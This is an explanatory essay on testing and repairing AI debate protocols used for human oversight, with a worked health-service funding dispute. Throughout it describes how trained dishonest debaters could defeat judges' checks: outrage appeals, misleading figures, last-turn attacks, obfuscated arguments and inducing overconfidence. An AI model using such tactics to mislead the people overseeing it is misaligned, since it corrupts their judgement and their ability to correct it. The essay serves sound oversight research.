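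n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.63, this is about 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.233) / 0.0049, or 710. Four groups need 2,840 judgments and six need 4,260. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, so the four groups would cost roughly $12,800 at that rate, before bonuses and fees. They also excluded 31 of their 400 participants for failing a check on the story or reading implausibly fast, so a tester should recruit perhaps a tenth more people than the formula requires.

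The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, which isn't true if many judges read the same debate, because one unusually good speech can mislead all of them. If m judges read each debate, the tester should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how much more alike two verdicts on the same debate are than two verdicts on different ones. With ρ = 0.05, each group needs about 1,030 judgments on 103 debates if ten judges read each debate, and about 2,450 judgments on 49 debates if fifty do. Adding debates is therefore usually a better use of money than adding judges to the same ones. For a similar reason, a tester who can afford it should train several debaters, since one is only a single example of what training can produce.

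The real gain matters most to the designer, but it is the hardest difference to establish. Detecting a real gain of three points, from 60% to 63%, requires about 4,100 judgments per group. With 710 per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about five points either side of the estimate, so a measured gain of three points would be compatible with anything from a loss of two to a gain of eight. A test of that size can detect a large loss to adaptation, but can't show that a small remaining benefit is real. The pass mark should allow for this, for instance by requiring the whole interval for the real gain to lie above zero.

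### Adapting again and knowing when to stop

The first adaptive debater is unlikely to be the best possible, so after the first measurement the tester keeps searching for a better one, lets the honest side respond, and measures again. A steady win rate doesn't prove that the debaters have stopped improving, because both may be improving at the same speed.

Kenton and colleagues dealt with this by pairing each version of a debater with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. If a newer critic does better than an older one against the same solver, the critic is still learning. Their critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and their solver about 40% of the way through, and neither kept returning to earlier strategies. A tester can make the same comparison between rounds by pairing each new dishonest debater with the previous honest one.

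A test that stops too soon can miss a late change. In one of the runs by Reedi and colleagues, prompts based on rational argument led until deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two of 20 rounds. A reasonable rule might be to stop when three rounds in a row have each lowered the AI judge's accuracy by less than a point, or when the budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, the designer should report that the debater was still improving. Choosing the rule in advance also keeps the designer from stopping at whichever round makes the check look good.

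The final measurement needs new judges and disputes that were not used in the search. Suppose a tester tries ten debaters on 200 judges each, and judges' true accuracy is 66% against every debater. By chance alone, judges facing the debater that appears most damaging will probably score only about 61%. Reporting that figure would exaggerate the loss in accuracy by five points, but testing the same debater again on new judges would correct the error.

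### Measuring verdicts that have no right answer

For a question such as whether to stop funding the drug, the tester needs a substitute for accuracy. The most direct one is the judge's belief about a checkable premise, such as the number of deaths the full programme would prevent. However, a judge can know the right number and still vote for the drug out of anger. Asking about the number also draws attention to it, so the question acts as an accuracy prompt. The tester should therefore wait until after the verdict to ask, as Liu and colleagues did with their questions about bias. Even then, some judges may choose a number that justifies their vote.

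Another substitute is the shift in verdicts towards whichever side uses a tactic, as in the detective debates. If 64% of judges vote for the drug when its debater appeals to outrage, and 48% do when the screening's debater does, the shift is half the difference, or eight points. If the check reduces the shift to three points, outrage has less influence under it. This measure requires no answer key, but a smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Judges who toss a coin or ignore everything they read also have a shift of zero. The measure also treats the two appeals as equally justified, which they may not be if the manufacturer really has overcharged and nobody has wronged the children.

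The tester can also compare the judges' verdicts with those of people who later receive everything relevant, including the budget papers, corrections to false claims, the best case for each side and as much time as they like. Researchers sometimes establish the right answers to factual questions in a similar way. For the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers, while the judges in the experiment had three minutes. If 45% of fully informed people would keep the drug, and a check lowers the share of judges who would keep it from 62% to 50%, the check has probably helped.

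The informed verdict can itself be biased, because whoever writes the information pack can slant it, and the people who read it may share a bias that no document corrects. Some readers will still disagree, so the tester can compare percentages but can't mark any one judge wrong. New participants are better for this than the original judges, who may want to stay consistent with their first verdict and may still be influenced by the debater. In the 2026 persuasion study, some of the AI's effect on participants' attitudes remained after five to ten months, though it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

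Each substitute can mislead in a different way, so a designer could require improvement on at least two of them. The tactics should also differ between tests, or the check may be suited to only one form of outrage.

### Signs that a check has failed

The clearest sign of failure is a gain that appears only against the unaware debater. If the gain shrinks against the adapting debater but doesn't disappear, the result is harder to interpret, so the pass mark has to include a limit on how much of the gain can be lost.

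Judges' confidence may also rise while their accuracy stays the same. Wen and colleagues saw something like this after training models with a reward based on human preferences. On the reading task, people accepted one trained model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers had barely improved. People's error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, and they became more confident in wrong answers.

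To measure confidence properly, the tester has to pay judges in a way that rewards honest reports. Wen and colleagues caution against treating their participants' confidence as probabilities, because the payments discouraged people from saying they were unsure. A better rule pays a bonus of £1 × (1 − e²), where e is the difference between the judge's stated probability that a side is right and the actual result, which is 1 if that side is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge who is 70% sure then earns the most on average by saying 70%. If judges under the check say they are 80% sure and are right 65% of the time, they are overconfident by 15 points, which the tester can compare with the figure for judges who had no check.

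A check has also failed if it makes judges reject honest arguments for being emotional, so the tester should report accuracy separately for debates in which the emotional side is right. The tester should also read the transcripts. If judges under the check punish any mention of the children's suffering, the honest debater for the drug may learn to leave it out. The verdicts may stay accurate, but judges would no longer hear something they ought to weigh.

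Someone has to check the debaters' claims against the budget papers, because judges' impressions of who lied are a poor guide to accuracy. In the 2026 persuasion study, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

### Consent, debriefing and publication

This kind of test deliberately tries to anger and mislead people. Before agreeing to take part, they should know that they will read AI-written arguments about the death of children, and that some of these arguments may be misleading. They should be free to leave without losing their pay. The tester can't describe the tactic in advance without spoiling the measurement, so they have to explain it afterwards. Liu and colleagues obtained consent and left out stories about serious crime to spare their participants distress. A study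 of outrage can't avoid distress entirely, but it can use an invented hospital so that nobody leaves with false beliefs about a real one.

The debriefing should give the correct figures, identify the misleading claims and explain how they worked. Debriefing matters because persuasion can last. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If judges have to wait before giving a verdict, some will read the debate and never return. They are the most likely to be left with a false belief, so the tester should send the debriefing to everyone who saw the arguments.

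Publishing the results is also risky, because arguments that reliably defeat a safeguard are useful to anyone who wants to defeat it. Liu and colleagues released all 68 of their debates, which seems reasonable for mild tactics in detective stories. More caution is needed before releasing arguments that a model has optimised to provoke outrage despite a safeguard, or that model's weights and best prompts. These can work outside a debate, and using them may take few resources. Hackenburg and Tappin's team made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o just by choosing among the small model's replies.

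A designer can publish the plan, the check's wording, the accuracy in every group and the analysis code, along with a few weaker examples that help others recognise the tactic. Other researchers could see the strongest arguments on request, after agreeing not to pass them on. Restricting access makes the work harder to reproduce, and outsiders have to take more on trust. The disputes kept for the final measurement should also stay private, because later models may train on them if they appear online, and the next test would then partly measure what the debater remembers.

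## Repairing a protocol that fails the test

When a check fails, the test results suggest where to start. If most of the judges who chose the wrong side also got the number of deaths wrong, they need more help with the facts. If accuracy fell mainly in debates where the critic saved its attack for the end, the order of the speeches needs to change. A designer can limit what the debaters do, help the judge, add more judges or vary the check. Debaters may adapt to any of these repairs, so each one needs a new test.

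### Limits on the debaters

A cap on length is the repair with the best support. Kenton and colleagues needed one to stop their critic from winning almost every debate, and they enforced it by cutting the critic's reward in proportion to any excess words. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep to 100 words a turn, and human judges still became more accurate. Debaters can therefore make useful arguments under a tight cap, at least about fairly simple facts.

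However, a cap can favour the side that misleads. The claim "The screening saved ten lives" takes five words. The correction, "That was the pilot, which invited 40,000 people. The full programme invites 400,000 and would prevent a hundred deaths", takes nineteen. In 100 words, a dishonest debater can make twenty claims of that length, and its opponent can correct five of them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their cap kept the critic from explaining subtle errors even when an explanation might have helped the judge. Short quotations from the budget papers could be exempt from the cap, but only when they answer a claim the other side has made. Otherwise debaters could pad their speeches with quotations.

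Simultaneous closing statements are meant to counter the critic that learned to save its attack for a turn the solver couldn't answer. Carro and colleagues had debaters write every turn simultaneously, because an earlier study had found that judges could favour the second speaker. They also ran each debate in both orders, since a judge still has to read one statement first. They didn't compare this format with ordinary turn-taking, so its benefit is unknown.

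The drawback is that nobody can answer a false claim that first appears in a closing statement. The detective debates' ban on new evidence in rebuttals would help. A debater might get around it by hinting at a claim early and spelling it out only at the end. The referee, who reads each turn before the judge does, could remove anything the opponent has had no fair chance to answer.

A designer could also drop rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with debates that stopped after the opening statements. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, the AI judge reached the same verdict in both versions 94% to 99% of the time. Stopping early uses less compute and leaves no last turn to exploit. But the critics in that study hadn't been trained to win, and the weaker judge that Kenton's team used did better when the solver could reply to the critic's bluffs. Dropping rebuttals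 is safest when the critic has little reason to attack a sound answer.

Letting the critic agree with the solution gives it less reason to invent flaws. In the format Elasky's team used, the critic could endorse the solution, and most of its mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers, not invented flaws. Training may undo this. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training with debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

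The designer could instead penalise baseless criticism directly, which requires auditing debates. Let w be the chance that a baseless criticism wins, a the share of debates audited and c the penalty, measured in wins. If auditors catch every baseless criticism they examine, and conceding earns nothing, a debater gains from baseless criticism only when w > a × c. With w at 30% and a at 10%, the penalty must exceed three wins to deter it.

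Suppose the designer sets the penalty at four wins. A bluff now loses the critic 0.1 wins on average. But auditors make mistakes too. If a sound objection to a subtle flaw wins only 6% of the time, and auditors wrongly call 20% of such objections spurious, the critic's average return is 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 4, or −0.02 wins, so it does better by saying nothing. Like a cap, the penalty can suppress sound criticism that is hard to explain. Auditors should therefore penalise only claims that the documents contradict, such as invented quotations. A critic would probably respond by making more claims that are true but misleading, which the penalty doesn't cover.

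### Getting the judge to verify

Adding a critic does little good if the judge doesn't check the criticism. In their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues examined samples of correct verdicts to see whether the AI judge had worked through the problem itself. Where debate helped, the judge had done so in at least 91% of the sampled verdicts from full debates. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, it had done so in only 31% and 53%, compared with 82% and 67% when it heard only from the solver. These judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, so adding a critic made them check less.

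Where debate helped, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. However, the two unhelpful pairings also had critics that were no better than the judge at spotting errors, so it's unclear from the study which problem mattered more. Elasky's team recommends checking for both problems before using debate. A tester could record how often human judges open the budget papers and whether they open them less after hearing a critic.

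A checklist might encourage judges to verify claims. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) report in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* that even professional judges rely heavily on intuition. Liu and colleagues suggest adapting proposals that Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich made for courts, including checklists and structured ways of considering several factors. The aim is to keep intuition but test it, as a dermatologist might recognise a growth at a glance and then check its features one by one. Liu's team says such tools have made different judges' decisions more consistent, but those decisions may not be more accurate, since judges can all make the same mistake.

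For the health service, the checklist might ask:

- Which document gives each side's main figure?
- Does that figure describe the full programme?
- What did the other side say about it, and did the first side have an answer?

The judge should complete the checklist before entering a verdict. Guthrie and his co-authors likewise suggest that judges who have no time to write an opinion should state their reasons before announcing a ruling. But giving reasons doesn't improve every kind of judgement. In an experiment by McMackin and Slovic, it improved people's estimates of the length of the Amazon but made them worse at predicting which advertisements others would prefer. The checklist should probably cover only facts, especially because thinking about reasons can also change how much weight people give to moral rules.

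A debater that knows the checklist can prepare an answer to every item and mislead the judge about something else. To make this harder, the protocol could let each debater add one question to the checklist after hearing the other side. The checklist would then include some questions that the debaters could not have been prepared for in training.

Judges also need a quick way to see the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the software highlighted exact quotations from the source text so that judges knew they were genuine. The health service could do this with its budget papers. But "ten deaths prevented" would be a genuine quotation from the pilot report, and it could still mislead a judge who doesn't know how many people were invited. Each quotation should therefore open the page it came from, with that number in view.

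Judges in that study also decided after each round whether to continue, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. A critic that saves its attack for the last round, without knowing which round that will be, risks never making it. But an angry judge may stop before hearing the correction, so the protocol should guarantee at least one reply.

### Letting the opponent name the tactic

Most people who judged the detective debates failed to identify which side had used a rhetorical tactic. The opponent could help by pointing the tactic out, though that study didn't test this.

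An accusation should be specific enough for the judge to check, such as "My opponent gives the pilot's result as if it were the full programme's." A general accusation, such as "My opponent is manipulating you", could be made in any debate. The protocol could require the accuser to quote the sentence, say what it leaves out and cite a page. Without such a rule, both debaters would probably learn to accuse each other, as the solver and critic did in mathematics. A dishonest debater might also accuse first, so that the honest one's accusation sounds like retaliation.

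Sometimes the opponent knows an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones, and the mistake could be in any of them. The debater for the drug could replace the single figure of ten with separate estimates for forty districts. Its opponent might be sure the total is too low but unable to say which estimates are wrong.

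The paper notes that such arguments emerged in earlier experiments without anyone designing them. It proposes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to choose which part of the argument to challenge. In the health-service debate, a simpler defence is to let the opponent answer with a shorter calculation of the same total. Multiplying deaths prevented per invitation by the number of invitations gives a hundred for the full programme, whatever the district estimates add up to.

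### Putting unbiased advice beside biased advice

In their fourth experiment, Cain and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it explicitly contrasted with unbiased advice. A warning alone may not be enough, because when Sah (2019) directly replicated other parts of that work, she found little or no evidence that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest made listeners discount the advice more. She describes this result as similar to that of Cain and colleagues.

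A debate already puts two sides next to each other, but both are biased because each argues to win. Comparison alone may not help. When Kenton and colleagues showed an AI judge two solutions by the same model instead of one, the model learned more quickly to exploit the judge. To use this remedy, the health service would need someone without a stake, such as an outside analyst, to state what the budget papers show.

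Advisers adapt to this remedy too, by exaggerating more. In *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them that 301 were filled. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots. These people earned a reward for guessing within ten of the right number, but the advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Among advisers who knew that a second, unbiased adviser would also give an opinion, 78.7% exaggerated by ten dots or more, compared with 50.5% of the others. Even so, people with two advisers guessed correctly 48.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for those with one.

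The quality of the second opinion mattered a lot. In another experiment, the second adviser either knew the exact number or had only ten seconds to look at the grid. Consulting that adviser cost either 50 cents or $3.

| Second adviser | First advisers who exaggerated | People who guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the number, cost 50 cents | 44.6% | 80.4% |
| Knew the number, cost $3 | 59.6% | 46.2% |
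| Had ten seconds to look, cost 50 cents | 66.7% | 15.7% |
| Had ten seconds to look, cost $3 | 75.0% | 8.9% |

Sah and Loewenstein think advisers exaggerated more because a second opinion made them feel freer to act selfishly. They doubt that strategic exaggeration explains the increase. An AI debater may not need such an excuse to exaggerate. But if training rewards it for winning, it too gains less from an exaggeration that a well-informed analyst will expose.

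The judge shouldn't have to ask for the analyst's statement. When a second opinion cost $2, 71.3% of people bought one, and those who trusted the first adviser more were less likely to buy. The people who most need an unbiased view may therefore be the least likely to seek it. Robertson (2011), in *Biased advice*, also concludes that laypeople are bad at recognizing when they need unbiased advice, though having it was the strongest influence on how well they did.

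Presenting the analyst as another party to the dispute could also mislead the judge. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told people how many experts on a panel took each side. Some people also read a comment from one expert on each side, and these comments distorted their sense of how much the experts agreed. If every document supports a death toll of a hundred and only one debater says ten, the display should make that clear.

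The remedy is limited to facts that an analyst can settle, such as the programme's yield. If those facts answer the whole question, no debate is needed. Otherwise, a debater could accept the analyst's figure and move the dispute to something the statement doesn't cover, as with a narrow accuracy prompt.

### More judges

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining judges in experiments with 507 people. The votes in this table come from a reanalysis of verdicts that people gave individually, and the last two rows give the accuracy of individual participants.

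| Human judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy. After the debate, it was 7.7 points more accurate than a single judge, but more than half of that difference existed before anyone had read an argument. Discussion barely raised accuracy in groups of people, and the small rise in groups with AI models could be chance.

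The researchers also used copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges, and gave some of them correct general beliefs about a topic and others mistaken ones. With three copies on a panel, weighted voting raised accuracy only slightly, from 52.5% to 55.3%, which could be chance. Making the panel discuss the question until it agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

In these panels of identical models, the majority tended to win whether or not it was right. An AI judge in a correct minority gave up its answer 25.8% of the time, while one in an incorrect minority did so 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed when the panels combined different models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, judges in correct minorities gave up their answers 11.1% of the time and those in incorrect minorities 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from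 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment can't separate the effects of the models and the personas. It also doesn't show that people would behave the same way, but it is a reason to collect votes before any discussion.

Voting can also make an adaptive debater more dangerous. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time, independently, their majority is right 71% of the time. If a debater lowers each judge's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 39% of the time, less often than a single judge. Adding judges therefore helps on disputes that most judges would get right anyway, but hurts on those where a debater can fool most of them.

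Weighting votes by confidence gives debaters another way to win, by making judges overconfident. In the study, human judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall. But the debaters weren't trying to make anyone overconfident. Suppose two judges choose the right side with a confidence of 45 each, and a third chooses the wrong side with a confidence of 95. The wrong side wins the weighted vote by 95 to 90. A debater trained against this rule could learn to make one judge certain instead of persuading two. An unweighted vote is safer until a test shows that confidence still predicts accuracy against an adaptive debater.

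### Choosing the check at random

If different arguments defeat different checks, choosing a check at random can work better than always using the same one. In this invented example, a debater must choose its main argument before it knows whether the judge will get a delay or an accuracy prompt. The table gives the judge's accuracy.

| Debater's main argument | Delay | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
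| Anger | 70% | 55% |
| A false figure | 60% | 75% |
| A true but misleading figure | 58% | 57% |

Suppose at first that the debater has only the first two arguments. If the judge always gets a delay, the debater uses the false figure and accuracy is 60%. If the judge always gets a prompt, the debater uses anger and accuracy is 55%. If the judge instead gets a delay with probability q and a prompt otherwise, accuracy in percent is 55 + 15q against anger and 75 − 15q against the false figure. These are equal when q is two-thirds, and the judge is then right 65% of the time whichever argument the debater chooses. This is five percentage points better than the best single check.

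The third argument, the misleading figure, removes the advantage of choosing checks at random. Accuracy against it is 57 + q, which can't exceed 58%, so the designer does best by always using the delay. Random choice can't help much when one argument does well against every check. The claim about ten lives may be such an argument, because it still persuades judges after a night's sleep or a quick search.

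Using both checks every time may be simpler than choosing one at random. If the combination worked as well as the better of the two against each argument, accuracy would be 70% against anger and 75% against the false figure, which is better than random choice can do however the odds are set. Random choice makes sense only if the checks interfere with each other, or if using both would cost too much or tire the judges.

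The draw has to happen after the last argument, or the debater may learn the result and adapt to it. The protocol also needs a cap on length, since a debater with unlimited space could use every argument at once. Keeping the probabilities secret would do little against a debater trained on the verdicts. The families might also object that chance had affected the outcome. A panel could avoid some of this by always giving the delay to two-thirds of its judges and the prompt to the rest.

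### Keep, replace, drop or withhold

The health service should decide how it will act on each possible result before it runs the test. These decisions use the pass mark set earlier, which requires a real gain clearly above zero and allows adaptation to remove no more than half of the apparent gain.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The check meets both parts of the pass mark | Keep it |
| The estimated real gain is above zero, but the check misses either part | Repair or replace it, then test again |
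| The estimated real gain is zero or less | Drop it |
| The best available protocol misses a minimum accuracy set in advance, or does no better than having no debate | Withhold the question from debate |

Suppose the delay fails because, as in the earlier example, it keeps only three of its ten points. Answers to the follow-up questions show that most of the judges who were wrong believed the programme would save ten people a year. The service replaces the delay with an accuracy prompt about the full programme's yield and shows an outside analyst's statement beside the debaters' claims.

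In the new test, judges' accuracy is 60% without the check, 74% with it against the unaware debater and 69% with it against the adaptive one. The real gain is therefore nine percentage points, since adaptation removes five of the fourteen points gained against the unaware debater, or 36%. With 710 judgments in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the real gain runs from about four points to fourteen, so the service can keep this check.

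The service also needs to limit how many repairs it tries. A useless repair has about a 2.5% chance of producing an interval that lies wholly above zero. If the service tests ten useless repairs, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will produce such an interval. Before adopting a repair found after several failures, the service should repeat the test with new judges and new disputes.

Even after the service drops a check, the remaining debate may not be good enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes experiments in which the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, and debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly. The service should therefore include a group of people who read the budget papers without any debate. If they are right 68% of the time and judges under the best debate protocol are right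 63% of the time, the debate is making judgments less accurate.

Even a protocol that beats this group may not be good enough for a decision about children's lives. The service might require, for example, that 90% of judges know the programme's true yield when they vote. Neither check in the example has been shown to meet that standard, because the figures of 63% and 69% measure how often judges choose the correct side.

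If the question fails the rule, the service can still use debate for narrower questions that it can settle from its papers, such as how many deaths the full programme would prevent. An outside analyst can check the answer. A panel can then hear from the families and from people the screening might help, and decide what the service owes its current patients. That panel may be angry too, but no debater will have been trained on its verdicts. The drug should stay funded until the panel decides.
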